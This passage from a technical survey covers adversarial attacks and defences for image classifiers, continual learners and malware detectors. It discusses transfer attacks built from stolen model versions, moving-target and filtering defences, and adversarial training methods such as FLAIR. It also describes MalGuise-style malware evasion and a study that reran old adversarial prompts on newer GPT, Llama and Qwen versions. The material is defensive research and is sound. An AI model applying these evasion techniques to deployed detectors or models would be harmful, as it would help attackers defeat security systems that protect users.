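The attack from version 1, which darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, backfires on version 2 and has no effect on version 3. An attacker who holds versions 1 and 2 can instead lower their average score by darkening both pixels, which fools all three versions. The defender can't prevent this by choosing other weights, because the score falls by 0.3 for any weights that add up to 2 when both pixels darken by 0.15. An attack built from one stolen version may exploit a peculiarity of that version, but an attacker with several can work out what the task itself requires.

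### Training versions to differ

Ding and colleagues make their versions differ by adding "hidden data" to the training set. These are artificial images that have nothing to do with the task and that the defender keeps secret. The method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network and record its features for images of each class.
2. For a class that needs protection, choose a feature list at the edge of the class and multiply it by a number between 1.1 and 1.5, which moves it further out.
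3. Take 2,000 images from an image generator and alter each one, with no limit on the change, until the ordinary network gives it features close to the chosen point.
4. Label these images as members of the protected class, add enough of them to equal 20% of its real training images, and train a new network from scratch.
5. Repeat with other points until there are 50 candidate networks.
6. After each breach, compute attacks on all the stolen versions together, try them on the candidates, and deploy the one they fool least often.

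The hidden images pull the class's boundary towards a point where no real images lie, and this point differs for each version. For a linear classifier with two inputs, Ding and colleagues proved that well-chosen points can prevent all transfer between two versions. Points chosen at random fail half the time, because both may pull the boundary the same way. For longer sequences, they proved only an upper limit on compound transfer, which rises with the length of the sequence. In their appendix's worked example, the limit is 0.17 for four versions and 0.37 for eight.

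They tested the method on CIFAR-10, seven types of skin lesion and the faces of 1,283 people. In sequences of eight versions, PGD perturbations from a single old version succeeded on average 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% on skin lesions and 2% on faces. Compound attacks succeeded much more often. The table gives their success rates on CIFAR-10. An attack on version 8 uses all seven earlier versions, and the cautious attacker submits only perturbations that fool every stolen version.

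| Defence and attacker | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data, usual attacker | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Hidden data, cautious attacker | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Hidden data and input filter, usual attacker | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden data and input filter, cautious attacker | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

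Hidden data alone worked well for version 2, which was fooled by only 7% of the perturbations that fooled version 1. It became less effective with each later leak, but still worked better than a new seed or a new order of training data, and much better than randomly chosen hidden data, which let more than 90% of attacks through from version 3 onwards.

Average accuracy fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.9% to 98.6% on faces. It rose from 88.7% to 90.5% on skin lesions, probably because the extra images helped a network with little training data. The main drawback is computing time, because the defender has to train dozens of networks to use eight. For this reason, Ding and colleagues could not test the method on ImageNet.

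These figures come from a favourable case in which the attacker aims for one class and the defender protects that class. When the defender protected three classes, the compound attack on version 8 succeeded 86% of the time without the filter. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer could aim for a class that has no hidden data. Selecting the best candidate may also make the results look slightly better than they are. Choosing the candidate with one set of images and measuring its final success rate with another would avoid this.

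### Filtering attacks from stolen versions

The input filter comes from Neo, the same group's earlier recovery system, described in *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022). Neo also used randomly chosen hidden data, but in tests its protection came mostly from the filter. With the hidden data alone, direct attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on average, and 86.6% of attacks made with a stolen version still worked on the next one.

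For each input, the filter takes the class that the new version predicts and computes its loss on the new version and on every stolen one. A perturbation computed on a stolen version usually fits that version better than the new one, so the loss there is lower. Ordinary inputs have about the same loss on both. The filter blocks an input if the gap exceeds a threshold, which Shan and colleagues usually set so that the filter also blocks 5% of ordinary inputs.

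A defence counted as surviving a breach if no more than 20% of attacks then succeeded. Neo survived about seven breaches on CIFAR-10 against PGD. It did slightly better against attacks that searched harder for a perfect perturbation, because these fitted the stolen versions more closely and were easier to detect. When the attacker imitated the defence by making new versions from the stolen ones, the number of breaches Neo survived fell from 7.1 to 5.4.

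Ding and colleagues' later test was much less favourable. After seven breaches, 56% of attacks on the eighth version got past random hidden data combined with the filter, compared with 22.5% for their own hidden data combined with the filter. By the 20% standard, their combined defence survives four breaches against the usual attacker and three against the cautious one, while their hidden data without the filter survives one.

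The filter also slows the service down, because it runs every input through all the stolen versions. On CIFAR-10, the time per image rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds after seven breaches. Blocking one legitimate input in twenty would also be a serious drawback for many services. With no false alarms allowed, Neo withstood at least four breaches on each dataset in Shan and colleagues' tests.

A spare version protects the service only if the attacker doesn't have it yet. Training several in advance lets the defender replace a stolen network immediately, but an attacker who finds them on the same server gets them all in one breach. Shan and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the training data and hidden images offline, and the spare versions should be kept offline too.

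### Rotating models continually

A moving-target defence changes the network regularly, whether or not anyone has noticed a leak. Morphence, for example, answers queries with a pool of ten networks. It makes each one by adding random noise to the weights of a common base network, then retraining it on rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed images. Some of the ten also get adversarial training. For each input, Morphence returns the answer of the most confident network, and after a set number of queries it replaces the whole pool. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) adds a detector that sends unusual inputs to the adversarially trained networks. The paper reports that both versions resist attacks better than a single adversarially trained network, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

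To test replacing the pool, they computed perturbations by querying the first pool and tried the successful ones on the next four. About 87% no longer worked on MNIST, but only 21% stopped working on CIFAR-10.

The inherited base network may be part of the reason. When Amich and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on the CIFAR-10 base network, its accuracy fell to 10.1% and the original Morphence's fell to 10.3%, so adding noise and retraining gave Morphence almost no protection against this attack. Both versions of Morphence did much better against Carlini–Wagner attacks, whose small perturbations tend to transfer poorly.

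Morphence-2.0 kept 28% or 52% accuracy against the same PGD attack, depending on how readily its detector flagged inputs. But the perturbation budget was 0.3, almost ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Changes that large should be easier to detect than those in ordinary adversarial examples, and the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector.

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested the original Morphence and three other moving-target defences on two datasets of Android programs and one of Windows programs. The attackers trained substitute models on either the defender's answers to queries or the defender's training data, without access to an old version of the defender's model. The best transfer attack, which first checked that a perturbation fooled most of four different kinds of substitute, reached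 success rates of up to 96% on both Android datasets and 42% on the Windows dataset.

The defences varied widely. Morphence stopped nearly all the transfer attacks on Windows programs, and another defence, StratDef, did the same on one of the Android datasets. Attackers who instead made changes step by step, checking each against the target's answers, got past both more often. Across all the defences, including some that don't rotate, these query attacks succeeded on average 72% and 90% of the time on the two Android datasets and 69% of the time on Windows.

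Two of the defences rarely changed networks in practice. DeepMTD makes new networks only when the system is idle, and MTDeep, which is meant to choose among several networks, kept choosing the same one. When Rashid and Such submitted each successful input 100 times, it worked every time against DeepMTD, MTDeep and Morphence. Morphence changed its networks, but only after about a thousand queries, and an attacker could discover roughly when by repeating one input and watching for a different answer.

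One recommendation is to mix different kinds of models, such as neural networks and decision trees, and to change them without letting users trigger the changes. For a defender worried about leaks, how much successive pools differ matters more than how quickly they are rotated. A stolen pool retired after an hour is still dangerous if most perturbations crafted against it also fool the next pool.

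### Relying on ordinary updates

Developers release new versions of language models to improve them generally, and users might expect old attacks to become less effective as a side effect. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same adversarial inputs on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. The classification tasks included judging whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. The adversarial inputs altered the instructions, the questions or the worked examples. Many of these changes had been crafted on smaller language models such as T5, so the study measures how later versions handle old inputs, not how useful a stolen earlier version would be to an attacker.

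The updates didn't reliably help. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on film reviews, with altered instructions and no worked examples. The last column gives the share of clean accuracy lost under attack.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, altered instructions | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0613 | 0.874 | 0.556 | 36% |
| 1106 | 0.189 | 0.038 | 80% |
| 0125 | 0.742 | 0.430 | 42% |

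Version 1106 scored 0.189 on clean reviews, where guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 0.5, because it often failed to answer in the required format. Its low accuracy under attack is therefore poor evidence about its resistance to adversarial inputs. Forgetting can similarly make a continual learner look vulnerable.

The same problem affects other comparisons. In one task, models were given worked examples and had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With altered instructions, the newest GPT-4 version scored 0.652 and the oldest 0.877. On clean inputs they scored 0.685 and 0.871, so most of the gap existed without an attack. Some Llama models did badly because one of the permitted answers, "not entailment", takes five tokens (the units of text a language model writes), which complicated the scoring.

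Liu, Cong and colleagues also repeated the classification tests every week on two GPT models. GPT-3.5's scores changed abruptly when OpenAI moved the default from version 0613 to 0125, rising on some tasks and falling on others. GPT-4's scores barely changed. All these models are now old, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how much one GPT version inherits from another. Even so, the study shows that a new version number is not evidence that an old attack has stopped working.

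Sometimes a new model defeats old perturbations without being designed to. People use Fawkes and LowKey to slightly alter their photographs before posting them online, so that a face-recognition system trained on the photographs will later fail to recognize their faces. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) found that newer recognition models overcame both tools within a year of their release. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a model published the following March.

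This is poisoning rather than evasion, but the perturbation is likewise fixed before the later model exists. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that someone who has posted an altered photograph can't change it once a company has copied it, so it has to work against every future model. An evasion attacker is better placed because they can compute new perturbations after each update. MagFace was also a new kind of recognition model trained with a different loss, not an update of an older one.

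### Why a continual update is not a replacement

To stop transfer attacks, a replacement network has to react differently to perturbed inputs. A continual learner's training makes this harder because it preserves what the network has learned. The two-pixel classifier shows how an update can preserve a weakness even without a penalty on weight changes.

Suppose version 1, with weights (3, −1), leaks, and the next stage needs weights that add up to 3 instead of 2. The pixels still match in every training image, so the gradient is the same for both weights, and training raises each by 0.5, to (3.5, −0.5). The perturbation from version 1 lowers the new score by 4ε, as much as a direct attack would. A network trained from scratch, with starting weights near zero, would end up near (1.5, 1.5), and the old perturbation would hardly affect it.

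Real images constrain a network in more complicated ways, but they leave its behavior partly unconstrained in directions where the images hardly vary. Ordinary training on new classes is unlikely to undo what the network does in those directions, and methods against forgetting, such as EWC, discourage such changes.

The method that pushes gradients apart, which Nasr and colleagues took from earlier work and call similarity unpairing, does the opposite. It fine-tunes a copy of a trained network on

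total loss = loss on the task + *λ* × similarity of the two networks' gradients

where the gradients are those with respect to the input and *λ* sets how strongly to push them apart. The formula resembles EWC's, but EWC's second term rewards staying close to another version of the network, while this one rewards moving away.

The two aims are partly compatible. Forgetting concerns the network's answers to clean images, while transfer depends on how those answers change when an attacker perturbs the images. In the two-pixel example, versions 1 and 2 agree on every real image but react in opposite ways to the same attack. A defender could therefore try to use distillation to keep the old answers while pushing the gradients away from those of the leaked version. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned for only ten epochs and saw little loss of accuracy, but they had the full training data and added no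 new classes.

Limited data also makes it harder for a continual learner to use the other methods. Ding and colleagues train every version from scratch on all the original data, and retraining with a new seed requires all of that data too. A learner that keeps only a small replay buffer can't do either without losing much of its accuracy on earlier tasks. An owner who needs to be able to recover from a leak has to store the old data offline or train spare versions while they still have it.

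A defender who has these options can compare them by training three successors to a leaked version 4, all of which should learn the same new classes. The first would use the usual continual update, the second would add the gradient term to that update, and the third would be trained from scratch on all the data. Attacking each successor with perturbations computed on version 4 would show how much each method reduces transfer. Attacking each successor directly would show whether it had become more robust or only less similar to the stolen copy. The defender should repeat the test with perturbations computed on versions 1 to 4 together, because a successor that resists one stolen version may still fail against several.

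## Adversarial training for continual learners

Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify every image perturbed within the budget, whichever network the attacker used to compute the perturbation. This aim is broader than that of replacing a leaked network. Adversarial training is the standard defence when all the training data is available at once, but continual learners lose much of its benefit at each new stage. Researchers have tried several ways to preserve it.

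### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst perturbation of each image:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *x′* in *B*(*x*, ε) of *L*(*θ*, *x′*, *y*) ]

The training program approximately solves the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, using an attack such as PGD. The program perturbs a batch of images against the current weights, updates the weights to classify those images correctly, and repeats. With ten-step PGD, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

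In the two-pixel classifier from the discussion of replacement networks, the weights (3, −1) and (1, 1) give every real image the same score, so ordinary training does not favour either pair. Adversarial training favours (1, 1), because the worst perturbation lowers the score by only 2ε with those weights, compared with 4ε with (3, −1). With ε = 0.08, an image that scored 0.2 falls to 0.04 with (1, 1), which is still correct, but to −0.12 with (3, −1), which is an error.

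### Why new tasks erase robustness

*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described the forgetting of robustness as a problem in its own right. A network may recognise a perturbed picture of a dog after one stage of training but get the same kind of picture wrong after the next, because the new training has moved the boundaries around the old classes.

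Adversarial training can speed up forgetting. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* attributes this to the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to a wrong class's score equals the probability the network gives that class. Suppose a new task introduces trucks, and the network gives a clean picture of a truck a 5% probability of being a cat, an old class. The gradient for the "cat" score is then 0.05. If a perturbation raises the probability of "cat" to 60%, the gradient becomes 0.60, and the training step pushes the "cat" score down twelve times as hard. Perturbing new images often raises an old class's score in this way, so training keeps pushing the scores of old classes down.

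Replaying perturbed images of old classes from a small buffer only partly counteracts this effect. On Split-CIFAR10, which divides CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes, experience replay with 200 stored images reached 48.80% accuracy on clean images. Adding adversarial training lowered this to 28.18% and raised accuracy under PGD from 0.27% to 17.86%. For a network trained on all ten classes at once, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less, from 91.81% to 79.33%, and gave far higher accuracy under PGD (50.93%).

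The same paper attributes a second problem, gradient obfuscation, to overfitting to the few stored images. Its evidence is that the input gradients of a robust continual learner and a robust jointly trained network point in quite different directions. This is weak evidence of obfuscation in the usual sense, because two networks can have different gradients that are both useful to an attacker. The checks for gradient masking would be a better test.

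Cho and colleagues report a third change. A robust network's loss is usually flat around each image, rising only slowly as the pixels change, but they found that this flatness disappears from old tasks when the network learns new ones. To measure the change, they computed the network's output gradients on each task's images just after it learned the task, then compared them with the final network's gradients on the same images. The average length of the difference, which they call gradient forgetting, was 1.64 for plain adversarial training on Split-CIFAR10.

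This number measures how much the gradients changed, not how large they became. A network whose gradients shrank to zero would also show gradient forgetting, though its loss would be flatter than before. Cho and colleagues therefore also plotted the loss around individual images for two methods. Both kinds of evidence fit their explanation, but neither shows how much of the drop in robustness comes from the loss becoming less flat.

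### The three parts of FLAIR

Cho and colleagues' own defence is FLAIR, short for "flatness-preserving adversarial incremental learning for robustness". At each stage it trains the new version on

total loss = new-class loss + *α* × old-class loss + *β* × flatness loss

where *α* and *β* set the weight of the second and third terms. The program computes all three from perturbed images of the new task, plus stored images if there is a buffer.

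FLAIR computes the new-class loss only on the outputs for the current stage's classes. It uses binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Ordinary cross-entropy makes the probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so raising a new class such as "truck" lowers an old class such as "cat". With FLAIR's loss, the label "truck" doesn't directly change the "cat" score, but it can still change it indirectly because all classes share the network's internal features.

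The old-class loss is a form of distillation. The program runs the perturbed image through the previous version of the network and trains the new version to give the same outputs for the old classes. In plain adversarial training with distillation, the two goals conflict because training on the label lowers the old-class scores, while distillation penalizes changes to them. Separating the outputs removes most of that conflict.

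The flatness loss compares how the two versions react to the perturbation. Write *f* for the outputs of a version and *δ* for the perturbation. For small *δ*, a Taylor expansion gives

*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*) ≈ ∇*f*(*x*) · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*H*(*x*)*δ*

where ∇*f* is the gradient and *H* the Hessian, both with respect to the pixels. The left side is just the perturbed output minus the clean output, which takes two runs of the network to compute. The right side contains the slope and the curvature, which would be expensive to compute directly. If both versions have the same difference on the left, they should therefore have similar slopes and curvature. Suppose the perturbation moves the old version's "cat" output from 0.20 to 0.26 and the new version's from 0.20 to 0.50. The two differences are 0.06 and 0.30, and the flatness loss pulls the second towards the first.

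The expansion doesn't show that the gradients fully match, because each perturbation tests the network in only one direction and the slopes in other directions can still change. The formula also ignores higher-order terms, which may matter at a budget of 8/255. Still, adding the flatness loss to FLAIR reduced gradient forgetting on Split-CIFAR10 from 0.96 to 0.58, as Cho and colleagues intended.

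FLAIR+ adds data augmentation to FLAIR, applying random changes such as rotations and colour shifts to the training images. Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and a continual learner has little data from old tasks. Without a replay buffer, adding augmentation to plain adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack only slightly, from 16.27% to 16.38%. Adding it to FLAIR raised that accuracy from 17.02% to 20.46%.

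### How much FLAIR helps

The table gives Cho and colleagues' results with a buffer of 2,000 images and a budget of 8/255. The last column in each group is AutoAttack's success rate, calculated from the two accuracies. TABA is Bai and colleagues' method, which Cho and colleagues implemented themselves because no public code existed.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Implied ASR (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Implied ASR (%) |
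|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.73 | 23.86 | 55 | 19.32 | 7.20 | 63 |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 57.78 | 25.87 | 55 | 36.47 | 8.20 | 78 |
| TABA | 59.94 | 24.18 | 60 | 28.44 | 7.16 | 75 |
| FLAIR | 63.81 | 27.65 | 57 | 38.66 | 13.45 | 65 |
| FLAIR+ | 61.29 | 30.06 | 51 | 38.04 | 14.43 | 62 |

FLAIR+ had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, it doubled both the robust and the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training, so the attack's implied success rate barely changed. The gain in robust accuracy therefore came almost entirely from remembering more classes.

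That comparison is a little unfair to FLAIR+, because a network that has forgotten its early classes is tested only on the images it still recognises. iCaRL with adversarial training is a better comparison, since its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is close to that of FLAIR+. AutoAttack fooled iCaRL on 78% of the images it recognised, compared with 62% for FLAIR+. FLAIR+ also seems to make images harder to attack, though the two networks may not recognise the same ones.

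FLAIR+ also lost less robustness on earlier tasks than plain adversarial training. Its robust backward transfer, the average change in robust accuracy on those tasks, was −12.49 on CIFAR-10 and −8.43 on CIFAR-100, compared with −59.35 and −29.24 for plain adversarial training. But it remained far less robust than a network trained on all tasks together. Its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 33.35%, while the jointly trained network of the same type in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* reached 50.93% with the same budget.

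Without a buffer, robust accuracy can be a misleading measure of memory, because a network that has forgotten most of its classes can score higher than one that remembers more. Plain adversarial training scored 18.98% on clean CIFAR-10 images, about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two of the ten classes, and 16.27% under AutoAttack. LwF-MC, a distillation method, remembered much more, with a clean accuracy of 40.24%, but scored only 14.77% under AutoAttack.

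### What to do with images near the boundary

Bai and colleagues' method, TABA ("task-aware boundary augmentation"), dates from 2023 and now serves mainly as a baseline. It collects images that the network misclassified when perturbed in the previous pass through the data, on the assumption that they lie near a boundary between classes. It then blends an old-class image with a new-class one:

*x̄* = *λx*ₒ + (1 − *λ*)*x*ₙ, with *λ* between 0.45 and 0.55

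The label is the same blend of the two classes. Training on these images is meant to keep the boundary between old and new classes where it was. On Split-CIFAR10, TABA raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 19.74%, from 16.71% for iCaRL plus adversarial training. Blending random images instead gave 20.36%, but its clean accuracy was 19 points lower than TABA's.

*Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, by contrast, keeps boundary images out of the buffer. It runs a ten-step attack on each new image and stores the image only if fewer than five of the steps fool the network. Bai and colleagues' results partly support this choice. When they put boundary images into the buffer instead of blending them, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 16.71% to 10.88%. Boundary images may be useful for training, but they seem to represent an old class poorly.

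The 2025 method also reduces how much training lowers the scores of old classes. Before computing the loss, it subtracts a larger number from the scores of old classes than from those of new ones. This reduces the probability of "cat" used in the loss for a perturbed truck, so training lowers the "cat" score less. After training, the network classifies images using its unadjusted scores.

With 200 stored images on Split-CIFAR10, these two changes raised clean accuracy from 22.42% to 43.34% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 15.53% to 18.35%. Both runs used TRADES, the form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs. AutoAttack's implied success rate also rose, from 31% to 58%, probably because the original network recognised little beyond the last two classes, while the improved one classified many more images correctly, which AutoAttack could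 then target.

### Keeping old gradients in place

Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, restrict the weight updates themselves. Let *X* be the values that old images produce at the input of a layer, and Δ*W* the change in that layer's weights. Their method, double gradient projection, looks for updates that satisfy two conditions as nearly as possible:

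*X* Δ*W* = 0 and (∂*X*/∂*x*) Δ*W* = 0

The first condition keeps the network's outputs on old images unchanged. The second keeps the gradients of those outputs with respect to the pixels unchanged, so that old images stay as hard to attack as before. The method stores the most important directions from each task instead of the images, and removes the part of every later update that lies along those directions.

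These conditions leave little room for change. In the first layer, *X* is the image itself, so the second condition would forbid any change. Ru and colleagues avoid this by giving each task its own first layer and output layer. The network therefore has to be told which task an image belongs to, which makes the problem much easier than class-incremental learning.

To save computation, they also relax the second condition and preserve only the sum of each output's gradient over all pixels. In the two-pixel classifier, (1, 1) and (3, −1) have the same sum, so this weaker condition would not prevent an update from the robust weights to the fragile ones. It still worked reasonably well in their experiments. Gradients on the first task changed more slowly than with other methods, and accuracy under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR100 was 36.6%, compared with 34.4% for a method that applies only the first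 condition and 12.6% for EWC.

All of these figures are for a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Ru and colleagues explain that with larger perturbations, every method they tried lost most of its robustness after two or three new tasks. Their 36.6% is not comparable with FLAIR+'s 14.43%, which was measured with a larger budget in a harder setting.

### Certified bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe. *SHIELD* (2026) uses interval bound propagation, which can prove that no perturbation within ε changes the network's answer. The method replaces each pixel value with a range, from the value minus ε to the value plus ε, and computes the lowest and highest values that could result at each layer. The image is safe within ε if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

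For the four-input classifier used earlier to explain FGSM, the original image scored 0.3 and the absolute weights added up to 6. With ε = 0.04, the score must lie between 0.06 and 0.54, so the image is certified safe. With ε = 0.1, the range is −0.3 to 0.9, so the image has no certificate. These ranges are exact for a linear classifier, but in a deep network they grow wider than the true ranges from layer to layer, so an image may lack a certificate even when no attack can change its classification.

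SHIELD trains on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss for the worst values in these ranges. It starts with ε = 0 and increases ε gradually, because wide ranges make early training unstable. To limit forgetting, it uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. For each task, the hypernetwork takes a short list of learned numbers and generates a separate classifier.

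The certificate covers any perturbation within the budget, including one computed on an old copy of the network. TABA, FLAIR and double gradient projection have no such guarantee. SHIELD's supplement plots certified accuracy for Permuted MNIST, a series of tasks that each put the digits' pixels in a different order. For the harder datasets, the supplement's tables report accuracy under attacks, which is weaker evidence.

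On Split-CIFAR100, SHIELD had 63.08% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 when the network was given the task identity. Its accuracy was lower under FGSM, at 46.48%, even though FGSM is normally a much weaker attack, because that test allowed a larger budget of 4/255. Without the task identity, SHIELD runs every task's classifier and uses the most confident one. Accuracy fell to 23.11% on clean images and 15.17% under AutoAttack, compared with 10.57% for a similar hypernetwork without the interval training. Choosing the right classifier is therefore a serious weakness, and an attacker can target that choice as well as the classes.

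SHIELD's comparison with Ru and colleagues also relies on a guess that two columns in their Split-CIFAR100 table were swapped. The table lists 67.2% accuracy under FGSM but only 48.0% on clean images, whereas a working attack should lower accuracy. But Ru and colleagues write that their method did slightly worse on clean images than the one with only the first condition, which is true only if the columns are correct as printed.

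### New attacks instead of new classes

Some defenders face a fixed set of classes but a growing list of attacks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) start with a network trained against one attack and fine-tune it as new ones appear. Their attacks include small pixel changes, slight shifts in pixel positions, and colour changes. Fine-tuning against a new attack tends to erase robustness against earlier ones, just as learning new classes does.

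To fix this, they penalize the distance between the network's scores for a clean image and its scores for the perturbed one. They proved that the difference in average loss between two attacks can't exceed a constant times the sum of the largest such distances under each attack, plus a term that shrinks as the number of images grows. So if neither attack can move the scores far, the two do similar harm. The penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under all three attack types tested by 5.48%.

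The distances in this bound are the largest that any perturbation of the given kind can cause, so the bound also holds for perturbations computed on another network. But training only approximates the largest distance, using a single attack step. The experiments kept the classes fixed, so they don't show whether the benefit would last through a stage of class-incremental learning.

### Old perturbations against defended versions

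Kim and Lee tested TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+ against perturbations from earlier stages on Split-CIFAR100. With these defences, one-step FGSM perturbations from version 9 of the network still made version 10 misclassify nearly 50% of the images it otherwise classified correctly. Against the four undefended methods, the same attack had succeeded 73% to 97% of the time.

A success rate of nearly 50% may be almost as high as a direct attack would achieve. Cho and colleagues' accuracies on the same benchmark imply that direct PGD succeeds about 56% of the time against FLAIR and 53% against FLAIR+. The comparison is rough because the two papers' networks were trained separately and attacked with different settings. If the comparison holds, the last update added very little protection to what adversarial training already provided.

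The design of FLAIR may explain this. If both of its distillation terms fell to zero, the new version would give the same old-class outputs as the previous one on both clean and perturbed images. Any perturbation that fooled the previous version into choosing another old class would then still lead to the wrong answer. Double gradient projection is also designed to keep the gradients on old images fixed, so a perturbation that worked before should keep its effect. These methods preserve the old version's robustness but may also preserve its remaining weaknesses. The gradient term that pushes a replacement away from a leaked network has the opposite purpose.

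If the learner is adversarially trained, the attacker also has a robust network on which to craft attacks. Between independently trained networks, attacks crafted on a robust network can transfer especially well to robust targets. Kim and Lee's test doesn't separate this effect from the effect of shared training history.

Liu and colleagues tested four general defences against SAE, their long-lasting targeted attack, on CIFAR-100. These included input transformations, which alter the image before it reaches the network; feature denoising, which filters the network's internal values; and random smoothing, which adds noise to the input. The attack's target class was "skyscraper" and its budget was 32/255. SASR is the success rate averaged over all ten versions of the network, including the first, which is attacked directly.

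| Defence | Clean accuracy, iCaRL (%) | Clean accuracy, Foster (%) | SASR, iCaRL (%) | SASR, Foster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.28 | 71.15 | 70.97 | 62.35 |
| Adversarial training | 61.57 | 58.30 | 41.26 | 51.26 |
| Input transformations | 37.95 | 32.78 | 52.69 | 38.45 |
| Feature denoising | 52.33 | 43.10 | 64.80 | 58.52 |
| Random smoothing | 47.05 | 31.25 | 60.68 | 42.74 |

Adversarial training offered the best compromise. It lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points for both iCaRL and Foster, and lowered SASR by 30 points for iCaRL and 11 for Foster. Input transformations lowered SASR further for Foster but more than halved its clean accuracy, which leaves the network of little use even if it rarely predicts the class the attacker chose.

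These results probably understate what adversarial training can do at smaller budgets, since 32/255 is four times the usual training budget for CIFAR-100. The skyscraper was one of the easiest targets for SAE, so other classes might need less protection. The undefended clean accuracies are well above the 64.89% for Foster and 62.85% for iCaRL in the paper's main results, although the SASR figures match. Because SASR includes version 1, the table can't show whether adversarial training weakened the direct attack, the transferred ones or both.

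In CIFAR-10 tests by Bunzel and Schwarte, adversarial training improved robustness by about 30% on average. It also lowered clean accuracy and may have caused overfitting to the adversarial examples used in training. An overfitted network resists perturbations like those it has seen but fails on others. An average can also combine a large gain against direct attacks with a small one against old perturbations, so a defender worried about leaks needs both figures.

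### Malware detectors that retrain every month

Malware changes constantly, so a detector has to keep learning. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied AdvDA, a detector for Windows programs that turns each file into an image. Every month it trains on a fixed set of older programs and 500 recent ones, and learns features that look alike in both groups. (The "adversarial" in its full name refers to two parts of the network that train against each other, not to adversarial examples.) Li, Akil and Bertino tested each monthly version on programs from the following month.

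They used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD has full access to the detector and slightly changes the pixels of the image. MalGuise changes the program itself, rerouting some of its function calls through added code that contains instructions with no effect, so the malware still works. It queries the detector for a score after each change and keeps the changes that look most promising.

PGD fooled the undefended detector every time, and MalGuise fooled it 13% of the time. Training on perturbed inputs helped against the attack used in training. The best defence against PGD reduced its success rate to 3.2%, and the most practical defence against MalGuise reduced MalGuise's success rate to 5.1%. But PGD still succeeded every time against detectors trained on MalGuise examples. Detectors trained on PGD examples did not consistently resist MalGuise better than the undefended one, and some did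 worse.

Li and colleagues explain that PGD makes small changes everywhere in the image, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. The training budget also mattered. With the alarm threshold set to flag 2% of harmless files, PGD at 8/255 fooled one detector trained at 2/255 70% of the time. Training with the same method at 8/255 reduced that to 9%, but the detector also caught 10% to 16% less malware.

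The defence against MalGuise needed to train on altered versions of only the recent programs. Adding altered versions of older programs lowered the attack's success rate from 5.1% to 3.2%, but it also cut the detection rate by 32% to 44% and made training take 77 times as long as it did for the undefended detector.

Li and colleagues attacked only programs that all nine detectors caught when unaltered, so the success rates against different defences have the same denominator. Continual-learning studies often neglect this precaution. However, it leaves a small sample in some months, with as few as 54 programs, and limits the comparison to the programs that are easiest to detect.

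PGD's perfect success rate on images may not carry over to working malware, because changing a pixel can change a byte of the program, and a program with arbitrarily changed bytes may no longer run. MalGuise is more realistic, and a leaked detector would make it easier to use. An attacker could run the whole search on the old copy, without sending any suspicious queries, and then submit only the finished program. Li and colleagues didn't test whether attacks made against one month's detector work on the next month's, but their monthly versions would suit such a test well.

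### Testing a defence against the previous version

The papers that introduced TABA, FLAIR, double gradient projection and robust replay measure robustness mainly with attacks generated on the network being tested, often only on its final version. Kim and Lee similarly criticise earlier defences for assuming that the attacker works with the current model. Adding transferred attacks would not take much more work. Cho and colleagues, for example, already had to attack the network after every stage to calculate robust backward transfer, so they could have kept those perturbations and tried them on the final version.

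A tester could also check whether preserving flatness helps the attacker. The tester would train two copies of version 10 from the same version 9, one with FLAIR's flatness loss and one without it, then test both against direct attacks and the same perturbations from version 9, using images that all three networks classify correctly. If the flatness loss makes direct attacks less successful but not the old perturbations, it protects the network mainly against an attacker who has the current weights. If it makes both less successful, the added robustness outweighs the shared weaknesses.

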